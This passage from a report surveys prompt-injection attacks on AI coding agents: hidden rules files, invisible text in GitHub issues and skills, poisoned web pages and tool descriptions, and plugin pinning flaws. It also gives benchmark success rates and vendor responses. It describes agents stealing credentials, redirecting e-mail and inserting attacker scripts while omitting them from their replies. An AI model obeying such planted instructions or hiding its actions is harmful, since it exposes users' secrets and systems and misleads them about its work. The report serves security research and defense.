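The best-known disclosure about invisible text in coding tools came from Pillar Security in March 2025. In *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, Karliner (2025) called the attack the Rules File Backdoor. The carrier was a rules file that looked like ordinary advice on writing web pages but also contained instructions in invisible characters.

In the demonstration, a developer with this file in a project asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page. The agent produced the page and added a script from a site the attacker controlled. Its reply did not mention the script because the hidden text included an instruction not to. The attack also worked in GitHub Copilot. Karliner gives no success rate for either product.

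The attacker needed somebody to adopt the file. Developers share rules files on forums and in public collections, and copy them from starter projects. An attacker could also propose a file in a pull request to an established project. Karliner found that the characters were invisible on the page where a maintainer approves such a request. Once accepted, the file would affect every teammate who used an agent on the project, even if they made only ordinary requests, and it would often survive in copies of the repository.

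In this demonstration, the agent wrote harmful code that could affect people who later used the software. No command ran on the developer's computer.

Neither Cursor nor GitHub accepted Pillar's report as a vulnerability in its product. Cursor decided on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept that position after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub replied on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

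GitHub's answer is partly reasonable, because a developer who read the generated page could have seen the extra script, even though the instructions that produced it were hidden. The script would be easy to spot in one short page but much harder to spot in a large change, especially if the agent's summary left it out. Cursor's position is harder to defend if it means that users should check their rules files, because an ordinary reading would not reveal the hidden instructions.

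GitHub already had a warning for characters that change the direction of text, described in *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text*. On 1 May 2025, it added a warning for files that contain hidden Unicode text and referred readers to Pillar's research (GitHub, 2025). Two weeks later, it extended the new warning to the page that shows the details of a commit, a saved set of changes (GitHub, 2025).

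These warnings help a maintainer who views the file on GitHub, but not a developer who copies rules from a forum, and they do not stop an agent from reading the text. GitHub advises anyone who sees the warning to open the file in an editor that displays the characters, such as VS Code, and check whether they are necessary.

### Tests of whether models follow invisible text

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models obey invisible instructions. Each test was a trivia question with a visible correct answer and an invisible instruction to give a different one. Graves tried two kinds of invisible characters on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with and without a tool for running code, and graded 8,308 answers.

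| Condition | Answers that followed the hidden instruction |
|---|---|
| No tool and no hint | At most 1.1% |
| Tool but no hint | 0% to 11% |
| Tool and an explanation of how to decode the text | Up to 98–100% |

Graves calls tool access the main factor, because a model that could run code could write a short program to decode the characters. Across all tests, the tool raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 16.9% to 71.2%. But some of those tests included a hint in the prompt, and without one, the tool had a much smaller effect. An attacker who controls only an issue or a web page normally cannot add a hint to the agent's prompt, so the rates without hints are a better guide to most of the attacks in this report.

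The hidden instructions were also harmless, so the test does not measure whether a model would steal a password. Wording them as an explicit attack lowered the rate for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 but raised it for Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have replaced all five.

An experiment by Johann Rehberger suggests that the carrier matters here too. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* describes how he added invisible instructions to a copy of a genuine skill, a file of reusable instructions for an agent. When a user invoked the skill in Claude Code, the agent ran a command without asking for approval, because Rehberger had turned on automatic approval. Like a rules file, a skill reaches the model as guidance to follow, which may be why the attack worked without the decoding hints that Graves's models needed. Rehberger was also trying to produce a working demonstration, not to measure how often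 the attack succeeds.

When he repeated the test on 10 February 2026, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible text and refused. He could not tell whether Anthropic had deliberately added this defense. Anthropic's chat website showed no such protection for skills when he checked it at about the same time. He also scanned OpenAI's skills and a public collection for the agent OpenClaw, and found invisible characters but no sign of hidden attacks.

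HTML comments need no decoding. In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) put harmful instructions in a comment at the end of a code-formatting skill. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air, then proposed actions such as inspecting the machine's environment variables, although the user had asked only for formatting. Both stopped proposing such actions when the researchers added a prompt with instructions to treat skills as untrusted and report anything suspicious, along with restrictions on what the agent could do.

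The result shows that the attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often it works. The researchers used one task, recorded only whether each attack succeeded, and counted a proposed action as a success even though nothing ran. The defense is also hard to apply generally, because people install skills so that the agent will follow them.

### How people use hidden text on GitHub

All of these results come from researchers' own tests. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo published a census of hidden text that GitHub users had written for AI agents. It covers 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, and the READMEs of the two million most popular repositories. The core of the data is every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026. Older items and all the comments come from an archive that captures only part of GitHub's activity.

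The researchers searched for text that GitHub does not display. They had tried searching a month of data for suspicious phrases, but 116 of the 123 candidates left after filtering were false alarms, many from people discussing or testing prompt injection.

About 4.9 million issues, pull requests and comments contained hidden text. Language models narrowed these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI agent, but 60% of those consisted entirely of text that GitHub had copied from a project's own templates. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed that 2,281 did address an agent, or about 16 per million items.

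| Use | Issues, pull requests and comments | Repositories with such text in the README |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 0 |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 80 |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | 23 |
| Attack | 43 | 4 |
| Total | 2,281 | 107 |

Coordination accounts for two thirds of the findings outside READMEs. One project's agents, for instance, post hidden notes to claim a task so that other agents leave it alone. Text that steers an agent's writing is often just as mundane, and 43 of those findings are instructions for an AI reviewer to write in Japanese. Many of the restrictions bar a contributor's agent from filling in the part of a pull request where a person must vouch for the work.

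The rate of hidden text in new issues and pull requests rose from 7.0 per million in June to 15.4 per million in September, mainly because more projects used it to coordinate agents. Attacks using hidden text showed no clear trend.

This growth may create a new weakness, because anyone who can comment on a public thread can imitate a project's hidden notes. The researchers found 47 notes, in ten projects, that recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. They saw no attacker copy a real note, and they did not test whether the projects' software checks who wrote a note.

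Nakibly and Babo define an attack as text that tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. They excluded owners testing their own systems and clearly labeled, harmless security tests. A person needs to make these judgments, since a language model had labeled 1,019 of the reviewed items as attacks and the researchers agreed with only 32. They found the other 11 attacks among items that the model had put in a different category.

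### Who the attackers targeted

The 43 attacks, 39 in issues and four in pull requests, amount to about one in 3.3 million items. The attackers seem to have chosen targets deliberately, since 24 attacks addressed a specific agent that the project ran, most often one that sorts new issues, and 19 were in repositories belonging to six large technology companies. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by studying the project's workflow.

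Nineteen attacks aimed to steal secrets. Another 16 aimed to use the agent to benefit the attacker in some other way, though 11 of these were nearly identical issues from one account. The remaining eight aimed to forge an agent's decision, such as whether an issue had passed a check.

Security researchers may have written some of the attacks, since six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works. The census still includes these six because those services can receive real secrets.

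The four README cases come from two texts, each found in a repository and a renamed copy of it. One is an instruction to visitors' agents to buy a digital token. The other is an instruction to coding agents to carry out a whole setup process without asking the user for confirmation. The researchers also found no attacks in 250,000 READMEs from repositories created in one week of October 2026, so new and obscure projects do not seem to be a source of README attacks on visitors.

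When the researchers checked on 10 November, the hidden text was still intact in 34 of the 43 attacks in issues and pull requests. Only one targeted project had removed it. Some maintainers had closed the issue, but an agent can still read a closed issue.

These counts are lower bounds. The census did not cover visible instructions, rules files, source code or commit messages, so it would have missed both the Rules File Backdoor and the visible issue in the Invariant demonstration. It probably undercounts comments most, because the archive that supplied them held only about 2% of GitHub's new issues in August 2026.

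The researchers also have little evidence about invisible Unicode in issues and comments, because they searched those only for HTML comments. They argue that this omission matters little, since HTML comments account for 105 of the 107 README findings. They decoded by hand every invisible passage in READMEs, in 1,777 repositories, and found one addressed to a visiting agent, which asked AI tools to praise a contributor's work. However, maintainers write READMEs and strangers write most of the attacks in issues, so the two groups may hide text differently.

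### Replaying the attacks and removing hidden text

The researchers replayed the 43 attacks on current models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model played the kind of agent that the attack had targeted and could request tools, but the tools were imitations and nothing ran. OpenAI's small model gpt-5.6-luna followed eight of the attacks (19%), one of them only in part. It followed four of the eight attempts to forge a decision and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets.

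Seven of the eight successful attacks targeted agents that sort issues. A small, cheap model is a natural choice for a job that runs on every new issue, so the most vulnerable model in the test may also be the most likely to be exposed to an attack.

A hidden attack can stop an agent from doing its job even when the attempted theft fails. The larger models resisted the theft, but Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. With the HTML comments removed, these numbers fell to six and four.

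Each model responded only once to each attack, using a short prompt that approximated the project's own. The zero results for four models are encouraging, but they do not show how those models would behave over many attempts in a real workflow.

When the researchers removed HTML comments, no model carried out an attack. This is almost true by definition, because every attack was inside a comment, and the researchers counted an action as compliance only if the model took it with the comment but not without it. The result confirms that removing the hidden text removes this danger, but it does not apply to visible instructions.

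Some products already filter hidden text. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* states that the service removes hidden characters, including HTML comments, before input reaches the agent. GitHub's tool server now does something similar by default. Removing all HTML comments also removes the notes that projects put there for their own agents. Invisible Unicode needs a more selective filter. Graves points out that removing every zero-width character would damage some emoji and text in Indian scripts.

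Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author instead, so that an agent receives hidden text from a project's members but not from strangers. This would also block a stranger's imitation of the project's own notes. But it would not have stopped every attack in the census. The repository owner's account posted 13 of the 43, including the 11 nearly identical issues, which targeted the agents of outsiders working on the project.

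## Web pages that an agent fetches

An attacker can plant instructions on their own website, or on someone else's site that accepts text, without access to the victim's project. However, the attacker cannot control when an agent reads the page, or whether one ever does, whereas a new issue can start an agent in a pipeline within seconds. Anthropic warns in its account of browser defenses that any page an agent visits could carry an attack.

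A page can enter an agent's context in four ways:

- **A link from the user.** The user includes an address in the request, for example to some documentation.
- **A search result.** The user asks a question, and the agent searches the web and reads some of the results.
- **A link the agent follows.** One page leads to another. Google, which scanned the public web for injected instructions in 2026, found a site that tried to lure AI readers to a second page that never finishes loading.
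- **A page in a browser.** The agent opens the page with a browser tool and works from what appears on the screen, as it might when testing a website it is building.

### Web tools in eight coding agents

The September 2025 study by Lee and colleagues covered the web tools built into eight coding agents. Four agents could search the web, four could fetch a page from an address, and four had a browser tool. Only one had none of these. Lee and colleagues identify the agents by the codes A1 to A8 because the vendors were still dealing with the reports.

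Lee and colleagues assumed that their full attacks would start from web content, although one of their three worked examples began with a file name. In the example for A1, the user had the agent fetch the attacker's page. The agent then changed a project setting that controlled approval prompts, much as Copilot did in CVE-2025-53773, and ran commands without asking.

The researchers describe these attacks as needing no user interaction or approval, but that applies only once the agent has fetched the page. A1's built-in fetch tool always asked for approval first, so the user would have approved the visit without knowing what it would lead to. Lee and colleagues single out A4 for fetching pages without asking. The lack of an approval step also made it easier to steal data from A4, because a request to an attacker's server can include private information. CVE-2026-54316 in Claude Code also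 involved data leaving through a web tool.

A1 let each extension's developer decide whether its tools required approval, so extensions could weaken A1's protection. Lee and colleagues checked the ten most-installed VS Code extensions that offered tools to agents. Seven, including Microsoft's own web search extension, did not require approval.

Two of the reported flaws received CVEs. Vendors dismissed some others as intended behavior, largely because the user starts the attack by retrieving the content. Lee and colleagues reply that people routinely search the web and clone repositories. The strength of the vendors' argument depends on how the page reached the agent, which differed in the two disclosures below.

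### A guide the user supplied: Google Antigravity

Google released Antigravity, a code editor built around AI agents, in November 2025. Later that month, PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* described how an online guide could lead the editor to leak a developer's credentials and code.

In the demonstration, a user who wanted to add an Oracle accounting feature to an application gave Antigravity the address of an online guide and asked for help. A passage halfway through the guide, in one-point type, described a fictitious tool that would help the user understand the work. Gemini, the model in Antigravity, treated submitting code and credentials to this tool as a required step. It collected both from the project and had a second agent open an address that contained them. The attacker could then read them in the log of visits to that address.

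Two of Antigravity's protections failed. Its default settings were meant to stop Gemini from reading the credentials file, but they did not cover every tool that could read it. Antigravity also limited which sites the browser could open, but Google's default list included a public service where anyone can create an address and see what is sent to it. Willison had pointed out a similar problem in August 2025 with the lists of permitted sites for ChatGPT and Codex, which included hosting services where an attacker could rent space.

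PromptArmor accepted the settings that Antigravity recommended during installation. These settings let Gemini decide when a person should review its plans or commands, so review depended on the same model that had been misled. The attack also required the user to have set up the browser tools. PromptArmor reports three other ways to leak data that don't need these tools, but does not describe them.

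A user watching the agent might have noticed the theft, but Antigravity encourages people to run several agents at once and check on them occasionally. PromptArmor therefore thinks users are extremely unlikely to review every action. This seems right, though PromptArmor did not test it with users and gives no success rate for the attack. PromptArmor also sells a service that monitors the AI products its customers use.

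PromptArmor published its findings without first making a formal disclosure because Google already warned new users about data leaks and had indicated that it knew about such risks. When deadbits reported another injection flaw in Antigravity, Google similarly called the behavior expected, or a known issue, and outside the scope of its reporting program (*Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs*, 2025).

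Google had licensed the code of another editor, Windsurf. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that Antigravity still contained flaws that Rehberger had disclosed to Windsurf in May 2025, before Antigravity was released.

PromptArmor records no fix. Google may have changed some of the settings involved in the first attack, but a later disclosure, 0DIN's *Faking the Pipeline*, suggests that a web page could still direct Antigravity to steal data. In that attack, the user points the agent at a web page and asks it to follow the page's instructions. Instructions hidden in the page's title lead the agent to leak a test key that the researchers had planted.

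### A search result: extensions for Claude Desktop

Claude Desktop extensions are tool servers that users can install with one click. They run with full permissions on the user's computer, without a sandbox. Koi's *Promptjacking* describes a flaw in three extensions that Anthropic wrote and promoted. These extensions let Claude control Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, and users had downloaded them more than 350,000 times.

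The extensions put text supplied by the model into small scripts without checking it properly, which is an old and well-understood type of software bug. For example, a specially written web address could make the Chrome extension run a command on the computer. Few users would enter such an address themselves, but a web page could lead Claude to do so.

In Koi's example, the user asks Claude where to play paddle in Brooklyn. Claude searches the web, and one of the pages it reads belongs to an attacker. Text on the page instructs Claude to open an address in Chrome to find the answer, and the faulty extension runs the attacker's command. An attacker could also use a legitimate site they had hacked. A server can recognize Claude and send it a different version of the page, so the user might find nothing wrong on opening the same page in a browser.

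The victim must have the extension installed and ask an ordinary question. Koi writes that the user would notice nothing unusual, but does not mention the approval prompts that Claude Desktop shows by default. With those prompts on, the user would presumably have to approve opening an address. Many would probably accept, since opening a web page is a normal step in answering a question, but a user who read a long, strange address might refuse.

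Koi's tests created a harmless file on the computer, which proves the extensions could run commands. Koi does not report how often Claude followed instructions from a search result, so the evidence for the bug is stronger than the evidence for the complete attack.

Koi reported the flaws on 3 July 2025, and Anthropic rated them high severity, with a score of 8.9. Anthropic released the full fix in version 0.1.9 on 28 August, and Koi confirmed on 19 September that it worked. Like the fix for Anthropic's Git server, this one did not change the model's tendency to follow injected text.

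The extensions also kept their broad permissions. In February 2026, LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* reported that they still ran without a sandbox. LayerX's carrier was a calendar event, and its instructions reached a more powerful extension after the user made a vague request to take care of things.

### How far the user chose the page

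The Antigravity user chose the attacker's page, which counts as choosing the attacker's item on the scale of victims' actions. The Claude Desktop user only asked a question, which counts as an ordinary request to the agent.

A user who supplies a link can check the page first, but this would have helped little in the Antigravity case, because the user would have seen a normal guide with an almost invisible line in the middle. The user could have judged the website instead, but programmers often rely on tutorials by strangers.

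An attack can also be more convincing to the model when the user supplies the link. Someone who asks for help with a guide wants the agent to follow its steps, and 0DIN's user explicitly asked the agent to obey the page, so an instruction to collect files may look like one more step. An agent normally uses a search result as material for an answer, so an instruction to act on the computer should look more out of place there. This difference is plausible, but neither PromptArmor nor Koi tested it.

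To attack through a search result, the attacker has to get a page into the results, and the agent has to select it. The user has almost no part in that selection and may only learn afterwards which pages the agent read. The same applies when the agent follows a link from a page the user supplied, since a trustworthy page may link to a hostile one. A browser tool can open pages reached by any of these routes, so its use alone does not show who chose them.

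The vendors' argument that the user starts the attack is therefore reasonable for some links that the user supplies, especially if the user tells the agent to obey the instructions on those pages. The argument is weak for search results, because a user who asks an agent to search the web lets the product choose the pages and cannot check them in advance without knowing which ones it will read.

### Injected instructions on the open web

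In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injected instructions. Almost all the pages came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They reviewed the matches and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About eight in every million Common Crawl pages contained an injection.

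| Apparent aim | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, usually by requesting nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the agent's task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The first row includes 157 attempts to make an agent run harmful commands, and another 13 injections attempted theft. Because some injections appear in more than one row, at most 170, or about 1% of the total, sought the kinds of harm in the two disclosures. Attacks were also a small minority in Nakibly and Babo's census of GitHub.

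Website operators were responsible for about 80% of the injections. Most of the rest were in content that other people had posted on a platform, such as job listings. Knowing that an operator was responsible for an injection is little help in judging whether it was malicious, because someone who builds a website to attack agents is also its operator.

About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page. These would not reach an agent whose tool gives the model only the text of the page. Pages can also carry injections for a long time. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

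Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models. They asked each model to summarize four versions of each page, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models followed the injection most often when the page was in plain text (3.9% of those runs), probably because nothing showed that the instructions were hidden from human readers. The rate was 1.1% for pages with their HTML markup. However, many models failed to produce any answer from the longer HTML versions, so the lower rate is not entirely due to better judgment.

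Small models followed 8% of the injections in plain text. In six runs, a model identified an injection and followed it anyway. The task was only to write a summary, and following an injection could mean something as minor as replying in German, so these figures do not measure the danger to a computer.

Google's scan, published in April 2026, also used Common Crawl and had similar results. It found a small number of attempts to steal data and some attempts to delete the user's files, mostly crude experiments or pranks. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the absolute increase could be small, but the company expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated.

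Both scans looked for familiar phrases, so they are better at finding crude attacks than careful ones. The passage in PromptArmor's guide was disguised as advice about a useful tool, and such a search could easily miss an attack worded that way. Common Crawl also omits most social media.

### Anthropic's figures for browsing and coding

In 2026, Anthropic published injection success rates for its models in several kinds of work. The table includes screen control, in which an agent uses a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because it resembles using a browser tool. The safeguards here are additional checks around the model, including probes that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it.

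| Model | Type of work | Without these safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% in 200 attempts | Not needed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 | 57.1% after 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding | 2.68% of attempts, 27 of 40 scenarios | 0.39% of attempts, 11 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |

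The figures for Opus 4.6, released in February, come from VentureBeat. Those for the two later models, with extended reasoning turned on, come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of the 40 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browsing scenarios.

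Opus 4.6 seemed much safer when coding than when controlling a screen, whereas Opus 5 seemed safer when browsing than when coding. These results don't show that web pages became a safer carrier than code within a few months, because the tests were different. In the September card's coding test, an automated attacker had practiced on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. The browsing attacks in that card were developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused on newer models. According to the card, these attacks still succeeded against newer models without additional safeguards, so the zero for Opus 5 may depend partly on them.

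A separate benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan shows how much the choice of attacks matters. For Fable 5.1, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 0.3% in coding and 4.1% in screen control. The coding figure is far below the one in the table, although neither measurement used the injection probes. The benchmark uses attacks that people wrote during public competitions that did not include Fable 5.1. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered about half of the coding runs because Anthropic's filters for dangerous topics had redirected them.

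These figures are also slightly out of date, since Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)).

Anthropic says it deliberately made its coding test generous to the attacker. Someone who plants instructions in a web page usually cannot practice on the victim's exact setup or make 200 attempts against one person. But each agent that visits the page gives the attacker another attempt, so even a low success rate could produce many victims on a popular page.

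## Tool descriptions supplied by a tool server

A tool description, which explains what a tool does, reaches the model as soon as the user connects a tool server, often before the user has asked for anything. A web page reaches the model only if the agent fetches it. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that the protocol doesn't limit the length or content of tool descriptions.

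A model chooses a tool by reading the descriptions of all its tools, so every description is in its context, including those of tools it never uses. Suppose Mira connects a weather server whose tool description includes an instruction to create an empty file before editing anything. She then asks her agent to correct the Sunday timetable. If the agent follows the instruction, it creates the file even though it never called the weather tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) calls this "line jumping", but the more common name is tool poisoning.

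The victim's action is connecting the server, which counts as choosing the attacker's item. Mira does this once, perhaps months before any harm, and all her later requests can be ordinary. Her issue-labelling workflow also dated from long before any attack, but she wrote it herself. Here the attacker supplies what she installs, so she has at least one chance to refuse it.

### Invariant Labs' tests in Cursor

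Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer described the attack in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025, about eight weeks before the company's disclosure about GitHub's tool server. They ran two tests in Cursor.

In the first case, the server offered a tool for adding two numbers, and the tool's description contained instructions to collect private files. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read a private key for logging in to other computers and Cursor's list of tool servers, a file that often contains credentials. It sent both to the attacker's server along with the numbers. The agent's reply discussed arithmetic and did not mention the files.

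Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the prompt showed a short tool name and a simplified view of the inputs, and even the expanded view left out the stolen key. Users also normally saw only a simplified version of the tool's description. Unlike the victim of Tracebit's attack on Gemini CLI, the Cursor user was asked to approve the theft itself, but the prompt looked like a request to add two numbers. The protocol recommends showing a tool's inputs before a call partly to prevent this.

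In the second test, a trusted server provided a tool for sending e-mail, and a hostile server provided the addition tool. The addition tool's description contained a false rule about how the e-mail tool worked. The agent then sent every e-mail to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient.

The agent never needed to call the hostile server's tool, so a user checking the log would have seen only the trusted e-mail tool. The user could have caught the wrong address by reading the inputs to the e-mail call. The trusted server had little chance of noticing it, because it received a valid request from its own user's agent. GitHub's server was in the same position when a stranger's issue led an agent to read private files.

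Invariant Labs reports no success rate for either test and doesn't name the model. It claims that the problem affects Anthropic, OpenAI and other major providers. That is fair as to how descriptions reach a model, but later benchmarks found that models vary widely in whether they follow them. The company recommended showing users the full descriptions, detecting any change to them, and controlling how data moves between servers.

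### What happens after approval

Even if a user reads every tool description before connecting a server, the server can later replace them with descriptions the user has not reviewed. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull".

CVE-2025-54136 in Cursor is the best-documented case of a change made after approval, although the change was to a command rather than a tool description. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported it for Check Point in *CVE-2025-54136*. Cursor asked the developer to approve each new tool server listed in a project's settings file, but it tied the approval to the entry's name. If someone later changed the command that started an approved server, Cursor ran the new command without asking each time the developer opened the project.

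The victim had to approve a harmless entry once and then carry on working. The attacker needed more access than in most of the other cases. According to the vulnerability record reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-54136*, the attacker needed either permission to change a project branch that already contained approved servers or a way to write files on the victim's machine. A stranger would not normally have such access, but a colleague or anyone who had taken over a colleague's account would.

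Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggered a new approval prompt. Tenable, a security company, states that nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) lists a severity score of 7.2, while Intruder's copy of the record lists 8.8.

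The fix covers the settings file, but tool descriptions come from the running server, which could change them while the file stays the same. A client would need a separate check to notice the kind of rug pull Invariant described.

The official public registry of tool servers does not record tool descriptions. It records a general description of each server, the software packages it uses, and the address of any remote service. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026 and compared these records across versions for the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. About 41% of these 8,900 had changed the meaning or destination of an entry while its identifiers stayed the same. In 370 cases, the server's address had moved to a different host.

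Kraishan does not claim that any of the 370 moves were malicious, and most were surely routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. Kraishan recommends that the registry keep versions of tool definitions and that a change of host require the user to consent again.

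### Plugin4Shell: replacing code instead of instructions

Pinning, the usual defense against later changes, means recording one reviewed version and installing only that. A flaw published on 17 September 2026 defeated pinning for plugins, which users install into coding agents from online marketplaces.

AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that they had received that version. Anyone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install different code while the installation still appeared to match the reviewed version. That code could do anything on the computer that the user could. The remedy is to compare the version received with the version requested.

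The researchers describe the attack as needing no click. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) adds that automatic updates must be on. The victim must also have installed the plugin earlier, so "no click" describes only the moment of the attack. The victim can't reasonably be blamed for installing it, since the plugin could have been harmless, reviewed and pinned at the time.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell*, for The Next Web, that by 21 September Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. According to AIR Security, marketplaces cannot fully protect users of an unpatched agent because the missing check belongs in the agent.

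Plugin4Shell, like an attack through a settings file, is not prompt injection, so a model that resisted every injected instruction would not protect against it. It belongs with tool poisoning only because both exploit the same weakness in approval. Users approve something once, and the software keeps trusting whatever later appears under that name.

### How often models follow a poisoned description

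The first large benchmark, *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), appeared in August 2025. It contains 1,348 test cases built from 353 tools on 45 real tool servers. Each case pairs an ordinary user request with an extra tool that has a poisoned description. Language models drafted the cases and people checked them.

An attack counted as successful only if the model tried to carry out the harmful action with one of the server's genuine tools, as in Invariant's e-mail test. Calling the poisoned tool counted as a failed attack. Across 20 model configurations, the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases.

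Attacks that altered one detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an e-mail, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that these are harder for a model to detect because the action still matches the request. They also took injected text that an older benchmark had placed in tool results and put it in tool descriptions. With one small model, Qwen3-8b with reasoning turned on, that text succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the text written for MCPTox. A tool result is the most recent text in a model's input, whereas a description is one entry in a long list. An agent's resistance to hostile tool results is therefore poor evidence of its resistance to hostile descriptions, and probably vice versa.

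MCPTox recorded the tool calls that models wrote but did not check what happened when software carried them out. In November 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli published the newest benchmark, which ran the tools. They tested 18 models in 12 configurations. Eleven used frameworks (software libraries for building agents), and one connected directly to the model for comparison. Each agent had access to a legitimate tool server, a malicious one and a folder containing a fake secret, and a separate server recorded anything the agent sent it.

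Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 runs that produced a result. Of the 45 attack scenarios, 26 relied directly on tool descriptions, and those succeeded 27.2% of the time. The other 19 used routes such as tool results. The table shows the overall rates for half of the models.

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
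| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The runs counted as successful had several different outcomes. The fake secret verifiably reached the recording server in 255 runs, or 2.8% of the total. In another 487, the agent contacted that server without sending the secret. Most of the other successes were calls to the malicious server's own tools, which only logged the request, so those runs could not have produced a confirmed theft. The true risk is between 2.8% and 22.9%, and probably nearer the higher figure, because a real attacker's tools would do more than log requests.

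The 2026 results do not support a general rule that more capable models are more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues had concluded that they often were, because they follow instructions better. Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs. But the attack success rate doubled from Mistral Large 2 to Mistral Large 3. How each company trains its models seems to matter more than their size or age.

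Comparing rates between the two benchmarks is risky. DeepSeek-R1 followed 70.9% of the attacks in MCPTox but only 3.6% in the 2026 tests, and the model is unlikely to have improved that much under the same name. The lowest rates need some caution because the attacks used published techniques, which may have been in the newer models' training data. The researchers also excluded Claude Fable 5 runs that the provider's content filter blocked before the model produced any output. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the injection but still followed its instructions.

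Instructions in invisible or encoded text never succeeded in the 209 runs that tested them. This fits Graves's finding that models rarely decode invisible text without a hint. If the user's software doesn't display tool descriptions, an attacker has little reason to use invisible text in them.

### Who is responsible for checking descriptions

None of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions before passing them to the model. Attack success rates were between 23.4% and 26.1% in nine of the 12 configurations, so the choice of framework usually made little difference. The two clearly lower rates resulted from features unrelated to checking descriptions. Pydantic AI, for example, does not load two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios.

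Shaikh and Montaruli also built a simple scanner that checks descriptions for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length. A scanner like this could catch crude attacks, but theirs rejected only 20 of the benchmark's 45 scenarios. It also wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they mentioned another tool by name.

The researchers sent five reports to four organizations, all of which rejected them. The maintainers of the protocol's software kit replied that the application should review tool calls. LangChain, which makes a popular framework, replied that its library is supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft and deepset said users should connect only servers they trust.

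Microsoft's argument resembles Anthropic's position on the trust prompt. It has some force, since a user who connects a server chooses to rely on it. But it depends on the user being able to judge the server, which is difficult when the software hides the descriptions and the server can change them later. Finished products could do more here than frameworks, because they control what the user sees. Island's *Your AI can be given secret instructions in plain English* mentions a March 2026 study that found significant weaknesses in how most of seven major applications handled poisoned descriptions. The November benchmark did not test finished products such as Cursor or Claude Code, so its rates do not show how often an approval prompt would have stopped an attack.

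### Malicious servers in public use

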